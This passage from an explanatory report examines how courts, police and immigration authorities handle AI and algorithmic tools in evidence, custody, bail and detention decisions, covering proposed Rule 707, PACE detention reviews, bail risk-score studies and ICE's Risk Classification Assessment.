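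Personal knowledge is a more interesting difficulty, because the recording captured the mother's exact words and the social worker may have forgotten them. But a court can listen to the recording without treating software as a witness. The recording can't show the rest of the scene, such as whether the mother was joking or whether her partner was standing behind her.

Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, writes for the committee of US federal judges and lawyers that proposes changes to the rules of evidence. The committee thinks the hearsay rule, which restricts second-hand statements, probably does not apply to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine whoever made the statement and "an AI process cannot be cross-examined". It takes this view even though a chatbot can answer questions.

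That seems right even for a model that can answer questions. A lawyer could ask it why it wrote "drinking since the funeral", but it would generate a new answer rather than recall the visit, and the answer might change if the lawyer rephrased the question. If a social worker admits that she wrote up the visit two days late, the judge can take that into account when deciding how far to trust the note.

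English family courts admit hearsay in cases about a child's upbringing, so a judge could read an AI summary without hearing from anyone who was present. If nobody can vouch for a disputed sentence in the summary, that sentence should carry very little weight.

#### When one person speaks for another

Criminal courts in the United States are stricter, because the Constitution gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), a forensic expert testified about a drug test that a different analyst had done. The Supreme Court held that an expert may not pass on an absent analyst's "testimonial" statements (broadly, those made as evidence for a prosecution), even if the stated purpose is only to explain the expert's own opinion.

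Furman explains that lower courts disagree about whether the expert may rely on the absent analyst's report. Most seem to think not, while others object only if the expert reveals the report to the jury. Furman's committee expects the Supreme Court to settle the question soon.

The ruling is about absent people, so it does not directly cover a conclusion that only software reached. But many AI-generated documents contain statements made by people. Suppose a neighbour tells a detective that she saw a man hit his stepson, and an AI tool includes this in a case summary. If a police expert repeats it to the jury from the summary, the defendant has still had no chance to question the neighbour. Courts would have good reason to treat the statement as hers, even though an AI tool summarised it.

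### Machine evidence without an expert

US federal courts have a gap in their rules when a conclusion comes from software. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to be based on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that were reliably applied. The rule covers an expert who uses AI to reach an opinion, but it does not clearly cover a technician who, as Furman puts it, merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and reports the result. A party could therefore find it harder to get a human expert's opinion admitted than a machine's.

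Proposed Rule 707 would close the gap. The first version, reproduced in the UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, applied the Rule 702 standards to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. Public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026 and was mixed:

- The American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis (LexVisio, *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses*, 2026).
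- The American Association for Justice thought it too broad, as Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* records.
- Some critics feared that it would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. The law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this" (Law360, *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*).
- The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases.

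Roth's reply also seems to answer the Bar Association, since there would be no gap to argue about if the current rules clearly covered a technician with a printout.

In May 2026, Furman's committee rewrote the rule. The new draft covers only AI, requires notice to the other side and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. In exceptional cases, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The committee decided not to publish the draft yet and to have technology experts examine it in the autumn. In June, the committee above it agreed to take no action for now. Rule 707 is not in force. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest the rule could take effect at more than three years away.

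Even if adopted, the rule would not bind state courts, which hear most American child protection cases. But many states model their evidence rules on the federal ones, and the draft is a useful guide to what a judge should ask about a risk score. One of its tests is whether developers have validated the system in circumstances similar to the case. An agency that offered Allegheny's score as evidence that a father had hurt his son would struggle to pass that test, because the model predicts removal by a court, not abuse. The notes to the draft also suggest warning juries not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

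Furman's committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes (fake recordings or images made with AI) but is holding it in reserve. Under the rule, someone who called a video fake would first have to offer some evidence of that. The other side would then have to show that the video was more likely than not genuine. A witness who recognised the voice might not be enough, because a good fake can fool people who know the speaker. Few such disputes have reached the courts, and only fifteen judges in a federal survey reported dealing with one.

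Australian courts have concentrated more on how people prepare their documents. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in Victoria's Courts and Tribunals* (2026) made 30 recommendations and proposed that courts work from eight principles instead of detailed rules. The Federal Court and Victoria's Supreme and County Courts are stricter about public AI tools than about closed ones, according to Hall & Wilcox's *County Court of Victoria issues guidance on the use of AI*. This mainly protects confidential material. A closed tool can still attribute statements to a witness that the witness never made, so users have to verify its output.

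### What a signature means

The Victorian report had passed a manager's review as well as the worker's own checks, which shows how little approval can mean. A signature on an AI draft should mean something different for each kind of statement in it:

| Statement in the report | What the signer should have done |
|---|---|
| "The boy had a bruise on his left arm." | Seen the bruise |
| "The mother said she had not drunk since March." | Heard her say it, or checked the recording and said so |
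| "The council received three earlier reports." | Opened all three |
| "The family's risk score was 17." | Found out what the score predicts and who can explain it |
| "The parents meet the child's emotional needs." | Reached this view personally and be able to defend it |

Software can suggest wording for any of these. It can also do much of the searching for earlier reports, because the signer can open each one and check whether the draft describes it correctly. For the last kind of statement, it is safer for the social worker to write down the conclusion and the main reasons before the software turns them into paragraphs. A social worker who starts from a finished assessment and looks for reasons to agree will usually find some, just as the Douglas County teams usually found reasons to keep the view they already had.

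The same order matters when software drafts a police report from body camera audio. Suppose the microphone picks up a man in the next room threatening a child, but the constable doesn't hear him above the noise of the radio. If the draft includes the threat and the constable signs it as a personal account, the constable has claimed to know at the time something they learned only afterwards. This could damage the constable's credibility and also confuse the question of whether it was lawful to remove the child. That may depend on what the constable had reason to believe at the time, which can't have been based on a threat they didn't hear. The draft may also leave out things that made no sound, such as a smell of gas or a child flinching.

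The constable should therefore write or dictate a short account before seeing the draft. The constable can later add details from the recording to the report, noting that they came from the recording.

One of the suspicious documents in Victoria described a family home with empty pizza boxes on the kitchen counters and "mildew creeping up the walls" of the bathroom. The description may have been accurate, but it reads like one of any messy house. A lawyer for the parents could reasonably ask the worker which bathroom it was, and a worker who had only typed "messy house" into ChatGPT, without visiting the home, could not answer.

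A manager who countersigns was not in the house either, so they can't confirm the mildew. Their signature can mean that they asked the worker about the statements that matter most, opened the sources for a few of them and checked that the conclusion follows. One question to the worker would probably have been enough to check the point about the doll.

The parents' lawyer needs to know that software was involved to ask such questions. A court report should therefore state which parts an AI tool drafted or summarised, and the council should keep the recording or the source documents. The mother's lawyer could then ask to hear the conversation in the kitchen, and the court would not have to rely on a summary.

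## Arrest, police custody and bail

When police suspect parents of abusing a child, they may arrest the parents as well as protect the child. In England and Wales, a constable can often make the arrest without a warrant, but several other people must then decide whether the suspect stays in custody.

A recent case shows how strictly courts treat those decisions. On 26 March 2019, Nottinghamshire police arrested a married couple whose adult daughter said they had abused her as a child. An inspector reviewed both detentions that afternoon. He spoke to the husband before deciding to keep him in custody. The wife and her solicitor were in a police interview, so he approved her continued detention without hearing from either. The police released the couple that evening and never charged them.

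In *Alan Searson & Anor v The Chief Constable of Nottingham Constabulary* (2025), the High Court held that the wife's detention was unlawful for the 2 hours and 14 minutes after that review. Mr Justice Wall explained that a review must happen on time, and that the officer must hold the right rank, be independent of the investigation and normally hear from the suspect or a solicitor. If any of these is missing, there has been no proper review. As in *Lumba*, the wife received only £1, because a proper review would have led to the same outcome.

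The inspector was careful, and his conclusion was probably right. A detention review carried out by a program alone could be just as careful and still fail, because a program holds no rank.

### Who can authorise detention, and for how long

The *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984* requires some of the people who make these decisions to be more independent of the investigation than others. The detention limits of 24, 36 and 96 hours usually run from when the suspect arrives at the police station.

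| Stage | Who decides | Independence from the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest | A constable | None required |
| Arrival at the station | Custody officer, normally a sergeant or above | Must not be involved in it |
| Reviews, within 6 hours and then at least every 9 | Inspector or above | Must not be directly involved in it |
| Extension from 24 to 36 hours | Superintendent or above who is responsible for the station | Not expressly required |
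| Detention from 36 to 96 hours | At least two magistrates | A court, outside the police |

Under section 42 of the Act, the superintendent must have reasonable grounds to believe that detention is necessary to preserve or obtain evidence, that the offence is indictable and that the investigation is proceeding "diligently and expeditiously". Software could help with the last condition by listing what the detectives have done since the arrest. If the list shows that nobody has worked on the case for five hours, the superintendent has reason to ask why.

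To detain a suspect for more than 36 hours, a constable must apply to the magistrates on oath. The application must describe the evidence, the enquiries made so far and those still planned. The suspect gets a copy and is entitled to a lawyer at the hearing. The court can extend detention by up to 36 hours at a time. AI could draft the application, but the constable swears to it and will have to answer for any mistake the software made.

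Under the Act, an officer of any rank can act as custody officer if none is readily available. At a small station that police do not normally use for detention, even the arresting officer can do so as a last resort, but must tell an inspector elsewhere. *PACE Code C 2023* adds that a sergeant or chief inspector authorised to act at a higher rank can give that rank's authority. In each case the substitute is another police officer, so a force short of custody sergeants could not use software instead.

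### Why the decision-maker must be independent

A detective who has just arrested someone already suspects that person and usually wants more time for questions, so they can easily confuse what would help the case with what is necessary. The custody officer has to consider whether the suspect needs to be held during questioning.

If a more senior officer gives an instruction about a detainee that conflicts with the custody officer's decision, the custody officer must refer it at once to a superintendent responsible for the station. A detective chief inspector therefore can't simply order a custody sergeant to keep someone in custody.

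AI could weaken the custody officer's independence from investigators without anyone intending it. Suppose detectives use a program to search a suspect's phone, and the same program sends the custody officer a recommendation to detain. That recommendation repeats the investigators' view, because it is based on the material they chose to load, but the officer may mistake it for a second opinion. A custody officer should know who supplied the information behind a recommendation and be able to see any evidence against it.

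Instructions from outside the police can't create a power to detain either. LCCSA's *R (on the application of G) v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2008), a case summary from a London solicitors' association, describes how police held a young offender for three hours while a custody officer asked prosecutors what the charges should be. The Court of Appeal ruled the detention unlawful because guidance from the Director of Public Prosecutions could not extend police powers. The Act now allows detention for a charging decision. By the court's reasoning, custody software that displayed "hold until evidence analysis is complete" would not give anyone the power to hold the suspect.

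Software is well suited to tracking the deadlines if its designers have read the law correctly. Solicitors Journal's *PACE* recounts how a 2011 High Court ruling on how to count detention time made 25 years of police practice unlawful. Parliament rushed through an Act to reverse it. Officers made that mistake without AI, but a custody system that calculated every deadline would have needed correcting on the day of the ruling.

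### The Kent case and remote reviews

In the late 1990s, police in Kent wanted inspectors to review detentions by video link. The local branch of the Police Federation, which represents rank-and-file officers, took the chief constable to court. According to LCCSA's *R v Chief Constable of Kent* (1999), the court held that inspectors could not carry out these reviews by video, because Parliament had expected the officer and the suspect to meet face to face.

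The government then asked Parliament to change the law. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 72* (2001) reproduces the debate in a House of Commons committee. Simon Hughes, a Liberal Democrat, argued that an inspector in the room might notice a detainee limping or in pain, and that a detainee might speak more freely to someone sitting opposite. He also thought a remote review could look like officers "going through the motions". The minister, Charles Clarke, replied that video could give a small station access to an experienced custody officer elsewhere. He accepted that telephone reviews were less satisfactory and said they would be reserved for extreme circumstances.

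The Police Federation opposed the change, while the associations for chief officers and superintendents supported it. An opposition MP, Nick Hawkins, suggested that senior officers were thinking about costs.

Parliament allowed telephone and video reviews of detention in the *Criminal Justice and Police Act 2001*. An inspector could use the telephone only if attending in person was not reasonably practicable and video was unavailable or impracticable. Ministers introduced video more cautiously, starting with a pilot at two Hampshire police stations under the Home Office's *The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (Remote Reviews of Detention)* (2003).

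The current Act no longer requires the inspector to show that attending was impracticable before reviewing detention by telephone, although video still takes priority where regulations provide for it and it is practicable. Inspectors can therefore do many reviews by telephone simply because it is convenient. Hughes had asked in 2001 who would check that officers used remote reviews for good reasons and not for convenience.

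The *Policing and Crime Act 2017* extended live video to the superintendent's decision and the magistrates' hearing. The government wanted to speed up investigations and save on travel and escort costs, according to *Factsheet 12 PACE*. These decisions have more safeguards than an inspector's review. A custody officer must consider video appropriate, and the suspect must consent after getting legal advice about using it. A parent or guardian must also consent if the suspect is 14 to 17, and consents in the suspect's place if the child is younger.

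Kent is a useful precedent for AI because the police had a practical reason for the new method and still needed Parliament's permission. Parliament changed how the officer and the suspect communicate, but an officer of the same rank still had to decide. Another officer must also write the record of a remote review. Section 45A (*Part IV Detention*, 2020) lets ministers make regulations for reviews by "an officer" who is elsewhere. Ministers could not reasonably use that wording to authorise reviews by a program, so Parliament would have to pass a new Act to allow them.

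### How soon a judge must be involved

Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires the authorities to bring an arrested suspect "promptly" before a judge or another officer with judicial power. In *Brogan v United Kingdom* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights held that four days and six hours was too long, even for terrorism suspects. In *McKay v United Kingdom* (2006), it explained that this review must be automatic. The judge or officer must be independent, hear the suspect and have the power to order release.

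English law normally meets the time limit comfortably, because the police need a court's permission to hold a suspect for more than 36 hours. A fully automated review would be less likely to meet the other requirements. A program is not a judge or a judicial officer, and although it could process what a suspect typed, it is doubtful that the court would accept this as a hearing.

The US Constitution sets a similar deadline but does not require a full hearing. In *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975), the US Supreme Court considered a Florida system in which a prosecutor's decision to charge was enough to keep someone in jail. The court held that after an arrest without a warrant, a neutral magistrate must decide whether there is probable cause (reasonable grounds to believe the person committed a crime). The magistrate can decide from written statements, without the suspect or a lawyer present. *County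 of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991) set the usual limit at 48 hours. After that, the government must show an emergency or another extraordinary reason for the delay, and a weekend does not count as one.

Deciding on paper, under time pressure, whether stated facts meet a legal test is much closer to what AI can do than conducting a European hearing. The question of an automated magistrate therefore arises more directly in American law.

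### Could software issue an arrest warrant?

The best precedent is *Shadwick v. City of Tampa* (1972), in which the US Supreme Court considered whether a magistrate has to be a lawyer or a judge. A court clerk in Tampa, Florida, had issued a warrant to arrest a man for impaired driving. The city's clerks needed no law degree and spent most of their time on jobs such as collecting traffic fines. They could issue warrants only for breaches of city ordinances.

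The court unanimously upheld the system. It held that anyone who issues a warrant must be "neutral and detached" and capable of deciding whether there is probable cause. It found the clerks neutral because they worked for the judiciary and had no connection with the police or prosecutors. It presumed that they could judge simple offences such as trespass and drunkenness, since juries with no legal training decide harder questions.

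Software might do better on these conditions than it first appears:

- **Neutrality:** A program has no friends in the police and gains nothing from an arrest. But its supplier might depend on police contracts, or its developers might have trained it to predict which applications magistrates had approved, in which case it would repeat any habit of approving too easily. A system that the court chose, tested and ran would be more neutral than one supplied by the police.
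- **Capability:** A current AI model could probably tell whether an officer's statement describes impaired driving. It would be harder to tell whether the officer had copied the same paragraph into every statement that month, unless the model could see the others. The court presumed that clerks were competent because of their job, but there is no such presumption for a program, so someone would have to test it.

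The judgment also contains a practical argument for automation. Justice Powell noted that a busy judge may give a warrant application "more brisk and summary treatment" than a clerk would. A program can read every page at any hour.

But passing both tests would probably not be enough. The court assumed that a magistrate is a person who holds public office, and it declined to decide whether a state could give the power to issue warrants even to a person outside the judicial branch. It described the clerks as working under a judge's supervision. To let software issue warrants, which can put someone in jail, courts would have to go much further than *Shadwick* did. They would probably refuse, though no ruling settles the point.

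Before a magistrate reads an application, software can safely check it for gaps, such as a missing date or a witness the officer doesn't identify. Both the officer and the magistrate should see the results. If only the officer sees them, officers may just learn to write statements that sound complete, and the magistrate will lose a warning sign.

### Risk scores and bail

Bail decisions rely more openly on prediction. Once someone has been charged in England, the custody officer must usually release them unless a listed condition applies, such as reasonable grounds to believe that they will not appear in court or that detention is needed to prevent another offence. Murder is an exception. Many American judges see a risk score when they make similar decisions.

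A risk score can help with the grounds for refusing bail that it measures, but each ground must be assessed separately. A father who has never missed a court date may be scored as low risk for failing to appear and still be likely to threaten the child who accused him. In England, before police release a suspect on bail without charge, the investigating officer must seek the alleged victim's views on protective conditions if reasonably practicable. The child may report a danger that a score built from the suspect's record would miss, such as his knowing which bus the child takes to school.

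#### What the studies found

The best-known argument for using algorithms in bail decisions is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues. They trained a model on past cases in New York City, where judges are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court. Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers relied on differences in leniency between judges. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, used the model to select which of them to jail as well, and compared the results with those of stricter judges.

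In the study's simulation, the model could cut missed court dates and similar failures by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in failures. These gains assume that the model's choices replace the judges' choices. The study did not test what happens when a judge sees a score and then decides.

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) randomly varied whether a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, received the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score based on nine facts about a defendant's age, charges and record. In 1,891 cases, the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on how defendants behaved afterwards.

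A later analysis of the trial is less favourable to the tool. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) found that the tool's recommendations did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that following the tool alone would generally have led to worse decisions than the judge's.

The New York and Wisconsin results do not necessarily conflict. The New York model was far more complex than a score based on nine facts, and the decisions it was meant to improve were different. The Dane County trial involved one county and very few decision-makers, so another judge might have used the score better. The trial does show that a good simulation is not enough evidence to justify using a tool in court.

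#### When judges override a score

Most bail tools let judges override the recommendation, which is supposed to catch the tool's mistakes. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured how well this works in one court system. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better, and seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to striking details of a case.

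This supports Green's argument that people's corrections often make an algorithm's results worse. It is weaker evidence for removing the override, because accuracy in the study was measured by defendants' later misconduct. A judge may release a mother despite a slightly higher risk because nobody else can care for her baby. If she then missed court, her release would count as a mistake in the study, even though the law may allow the judge to consider the baby.

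To learn from the successful 10%, courts could ask judges to record the fact that led them to disagree with the score, then tell them how those cases turned out. "He has started a job and his employer is here" is a better reason than "I have a bad feeling about him", and over a year a judge could see which kinds of reasons had led to good decisions.

#### *State v. Loomis*

The leading American ruling on risk scores in criminal courts is about sentencing rather than bail. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges over a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and mentioned that COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, had rated him high risk. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the tool's maker treated its method as a trade secret.

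In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence given by a judge who had considered the defendant's risk score. The court allowed judges to consider such scores but not to use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Reports containing a score must also warn the judge that the tool's method is secret, that there are doubts about how it treats minority defendants, and that it relies on data from groups of offenders.

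The ruling protects the judge's role less in practice than its wording suggests. A judge who has read "high risk" can list other reasons for a sentence and may not know how much the score affected it. The warnings describe the tool's weaknesses but not how often it is wrong about people like Loomis. *Loomis* does not directly govern bail, but the argument for disclosure seems at least as strong there, because a bail judge often has only a few minutes to decide and the defendant has not been convicted of the charge.

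### Children in custody

Under Article 37 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, governments may detain a child only as a "last resort" and for the shortest appropriate time. English law partly reflects this once a child has been charged. If a custody officer refuses bail to someone under 18, the officer must normally have the child moved from the police station to local authority accommodation. The law allows two exceptions, and an officer who relies on one must certify which it is so that the court can see it.

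The first exception is that the move is impracticable. The second applies to children aged 12 or over and requires the officer to certify that no secure accommodation is available and that other local authority accommodation would not adequately protect the public from serious harm by the child.

Software could contact every secure home in the region within minutes and record the answers, which would make it harder to write "nothing available" after one phone call. But the officer has to judge the danger to the public. For a child charged with a violent or sexual offence, "serious harm" means death or serious injury from further offences of that kind. A 13-year-old who keeps stealing bicycles could have a high general reoffending score, but that would not justify keeping him in a cell overnight.

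## Immigration detention

In the United States, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security, both seeks to deport people and makes the first decision about whether to detain them. An ICE officer must make that decision within 48 hours of the arrest. An immigration judge can review it, but the person may wait weeks or months for the review.

The law requires ICE to keep some people in detention. For most others, the Immigration and Nationality Act lets ICE continue to detain them, release them on a bond of at least $1,500, or release them on conditions without a bond. A regulation allows an officer to release people who satisfy the officer that they are not dangerous and will probably attend their hearings.

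Since 2013, officers have made this decision with the help of a program called the Risk Classification Assessment. In June 2017, ICE changed the program so that it could no longer recommend release. Officers kept the same legal power to release people but used it about half as often.

### How the tool works

Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, describe the process:

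1. An officer interviews the person and records any "special vulnerability", such as a serious illness, pregnancy or being a child's sole carer.
2. The program checks immigration and criminal records for anything that makes detention mandatory.
3. It scores the person's danger to the public, mostly from FBI records, and their risk of absconding. The absconding score originally drew on matters such as family ties, a stable address and having a lawyer.
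4. It rates each risk as low, medium or high, and combines the ratings into a recommendation.
5. The officer agrees or disagrees, and must give reasons for disagreeing.
6. A supervisor makes the final decision.

The program could originally make four recommendations: detain without bond, detain but allow release on bond, release, or leave the choice to the supervisor.

An ICE spokesman told Vice that "final custody decisions are always made by ICE deportation officers". That correctly describes the procedure, but outsiders had little chance to check how it worked in practice. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) published the scoring rules for the first time, after more than six years of requests and litigation to obtain them. The researchers also asked for evidence that the risk factors predicted anything, and received none.

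ICE does not show the tool's results to detainees, their lawyers or immigration judges. A judge reviewing a mother's detention would therefore not know that ICE's own tool had rated her low risk on both counts.

### How bond and release disappeared

ICE removed the bond recommendation in February 2015, under President Obama. The same update made a person's date of entry into the country the main factor in the absconding score and raised drug possession from a low to a medium danger.

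President Trump issued an executive order on immigration enforcement in January 2017, and the department then told officers to treat all immigration violations alike. In New York, supervisors began to override the tool's recommendations more often for people it rated as a low danger to the public. Koulish and Evans found that these overrides rose from about 15% in February to almost 40% in May.

On 5 June, ICE removed the program's option to recommend release. It also made the program refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often. As a result, more than nine in ten recommendations were for detention.

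Koulish and Evans give the final decisions in the New York area for people whose detention was not mandatory:

| Year | Detained without bond | Allowed bond | Released | Detained without bond, among people rated low on both risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 60% | 22% | 19% | 44% |
| 2014 | 60% | 14% | 26% | 35% |
| 2015 | 92% | 2% | 6% | 76% |
| 2016 | 94% | 0% | 5% | 61% |
| 2017 | 97% | 0% | 2% | 86% |
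| 2018 | 98% | 0% | 2% | 96% |
| 2019 (part) | 98% | 0% | 2% | 96% |

The biggest change in New York came when the program stopped suggesting bond in 2015, two years before the change that attracted the most attention. Supervisors could still legally set a bond, but from 2016 to 2019 they did so in seven of about 9,500 cases. ICE's enforcement priorities changed at about the same time, so the software may not explain the whole drop, but it is hard to believe that supervisors considered bond in each case and rejected it almost every time.

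Staff had once been more lenient than the program. In 2013, it recommended release for 61 people in New York, but supervisors released 960. Many of those released without its recommendation probably came from the 1,181 cases that the program left to supervisors.

### Did the software cause the detentions?

In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) compared decisions made shortly before and after 5 June 2017. Releases, including those on bond, fell suddenly on that date, from about 10% to about 5% of decisions. The people ICE arrested in early June were probably much like those it arrested in late May, so something that changed on 5 June likely caused the drop.

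After the change, the program made many more detention recommendations, but officers disagreed with them only slightly more often. Supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release.

Koulish and Evans argue that the staff influenced the software more than it influenced them. Supervisors in New York were already rejecting the software's recommendations months before ICE changed it, and ICE measured its success partly by how rarely supervisors overrode it. The department also described removing the release recommendation as a policy measure, saying in 2018 that it had done so to "better align" ICE's processes with the executive order, according to Defense One (2018).

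The two findings are compatible. Hausman notes that officers were already overriding well over half of the tool's release recommendations before June. If the tool had only recorded what they would have done anyway, deleting the release recommendation would have made little difference, but releases halved. A gradual change in attitudes during the spring does not easily explain a sudden fall in June.

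Hausman could not separate the effect of the new recommendations from that of changes to the absconding scores. If managers gave officers new instructions on the same day, those could also account for part of the fall. Hausman was an expert for people suing ICE over its detention practices, and the civil liberties group NYCLU (2020) published his declaration in their case.

Most likely, political leaders wanted more detention, many staff had already started to comply, and the software change extended the policy to officers who would still have followed a recommendation to release. The software therefore caused some detentions, though people set the policy behind it.

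Hausman also found that ICE officers almost never overrode a recommendation to detain, whereas judges in one study of criminal courts overrode more than half of such recommendations. He suggests that the difference may arise because officers answer to their supervisors and so lack independence. English law guards against a similar problem by keeping a custody officer out of the investigation.

The New York figures also show that a lower override rate does not necessarily mean a better tool. Supervisors' overrides fell sharply in June 2017 because ICE had changed the tool to recommend what supervisors were already doing. An agency that publishes its override rate should also publish every change to the tool.

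#### Who has to give reasons

The department's inspector general examined the tool in June 2024 with the opposite concern, that ICE was releasing people it should have detained. According to HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*, officers had not run the assessment for 33% of detained people. Over two years, ICE released 11,754 people whom the tool had recommended detaining, about 3% of the total. In a sample of those cases, 71% lacked a sufficient written justification.

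That criticism of the paperwork is fair, but HSToday also reports that the tool had rated only 328 of those released as a high risk to public safety. The procedure requires officers to explain their decision only when they disagree with the tool. When nearly every recommendation is to detain, an officer who wants to release someone has to write a justification and risk a supervisor's refusal, but can detain the same person just by agreeing.

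The office that oversaw the process had closed in January 2017, and ICE had not given its job to anyone else. So when ICE deleted the release option five months later, apparently no office was responsible for checking how the tool was used.

### *Velesaca v. Decker*

In February 2020, Jose Velesaca, an Ecuadorian man living in New York, sued ICE on behalf of people whom its New York office had detained without bond. He argued that the office had a secret policy of detaining almost everyone it arrested. NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al* reports that the office released about 47% of the people it considered low risk until June 2017, and 3% afterwards.

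ICE replied that no such policy existed. A senior official in the New York office said that staff considered each person individually, and that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in fiscal year 2019 involved someone with a conviction or pending criminal charge. This could explain a high detention rate overall, but it is a weaker explanation for the fall among people whom ICE's own tool had rated low risk.

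Federal law prevents courts from reviewing ICE's discretionary judgement about whether to release a particular person. Velesaca's lawyers instead argued that nobody was exercising that judgement. In the case, also known as *Velesaca v. Wolf*, Judge Hellerstein noted that courts had inferred unwritten policies from statistics before. In one earlier case, four ICE offices had refused 92% to 100% of parole requests, though the agency had previously granted more than 90% of requests from asylum seekers.

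On 31 March 2020, Hellerstein ordered the New York office to return to individual assessments. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*, he found that Velesaca's side was likely to prove the policy existed. The government had accepted that such a policy would be inconsistent with the Act and its regulations, at least unless ICE first went through formal rulemaking. The case later settled without a final ruling.

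An individual assessment might not have freed Velesaca. An immigration judge refused him bond that March because of his record of drink-driving. The claimants in *Lumba*, who would have stayed in detention anyway, won only £1 each in damages. But the New York case was about future decisions, so the remedy was an order to assess people properly.

#### The settlement and its results

According to The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* (2022), the 2022 settlement requires ICE's New York office to consider release in every case, including release on bond or with monitoring. Officers must also consider disabilities and other vulnerabilities, record their assessment and receive training. Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022) adds that ICE need not reach any particular result but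 may not adopt a blanket policy of refusing release.

Judge Hellerstein ruled that ICE was violating the settlement and found that the office had not changed its practices "in any measurable way". Newsday's coverage of the ruling reported that the office released 0.8% of people and set a bond for another 0.4% between March 2022 and February 2025. Before June 2017, it had released about 16% and set a bond for another 13%.

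Most of that period fell under President Biden, so Trump's policies can't be the only explanation. The timing also suggests that restoring the release option in the software would not have been enough. Officers can complete a form for each person and still reach the same answer every time. A court or inspector checking whether officers are really deciding each case has to look at the results as well as the forms, especially how often low-risk people are released.

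### "High-impact" status and human review

The department now makes a similar argument about its newer AI tools. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, explains that the department has declined to classify several immigration enforcement tools as high-impact under M-25-21, a White House memorandum that presumes they are. The department argues that staff review the tools' output and do not rely on it fully, so it is not "a principal basis" for their decisions.

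One example is a surveillance tower that scans the border and alerts agents when it detects what may be a person. The department says the tower only alerts them. Froude, an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go.

Froude also argues that people cannot ignore an output once they have seen it. That is plausible, but the argument is too broad, because it would make almost any information tool a principal basis for what its users do next. A better test would be whether decisions change when the output changes. The Risk Classification Assessment would easily meet that test, because releases halved when ICE changed its recommendations, even though an officer and a supervisor reviewed them.

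Rules on detention tools should cover both fixed scoring formulas and neural networks, because it makes little difference to the detained person which one produced the recommendation. If the rules covered only AI, an agency could also try to avoid them by arguing that a fixed formula is not AI.

Publishing a classification and the reasons for it at least lets outsiders challenge it. But Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE have not met even the government's minimal transparency standards.

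### When the legislature removes the choice

Congress can also remove officers' discretion openly. The Laken Riley Act requires detention for immigrants accused of certain crimes, including shoplifting. Congress has already made the decision about release in these cases, so an officer who detains someone under the Act has no choice to delegate. People who think the law is cruel or unconstitutional can read it and see who voted for it.

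The dispute now before the US Supreme Court concerns how far Congress has done this. Under a 1996 law, certain immigrants "seeking admission" to the country "shall be detained" during their deportation cases. Earlier administrations applied it mainly to people who had recently crossed the border. Since July 2025, the Trump administration has applied it to almost everyone without legal status, however long they have lived in the United States, and has denied them bond hearings.

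Roll Call's *Trump’s immigration detention policy to face justices* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 the court agreed to hear the case of Ricardo Aparecido Barbosa da Cunha, a Brazilian who entered the country in 2005. He had applied for asylum and held a work permit when ICE detained him in 2025. The federal appeals court in New York ruled that the law did not require his detention, reasoning that Congress would not have made such a radical change so indirectly.

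*ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants* (Villagran, 2026) reports that nine of the eleven federal appeals courts to consider the policy have rejected it, as have more than 500 federal judges in some 20,000 cases. These rulings are strong evidence that the government's reading of the law is difficult to defend, but they do not bind the Supreme Court.

If the government wins, officers will be unable to choose whether to release most of these people, so a risk score won't affect whether they stay in detention. If it loses, officers will have to consider release again, though the experience in New York suggests that many may still refuse it to nearly everyone. The people they detain could at least ask an immigration judge for bond, although those judges work for the Department of Justice and the government can dismiss them.

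Mandatory detention may also have limits. Law360's *Justices To Review Bond For Detained Noncitizens* reports that the Supreme Court has separately agreed to decide whether people held because of criminal convictions or alleged links to terrorism are entitled to a bond hearing once their detention becomes unreasonably long.

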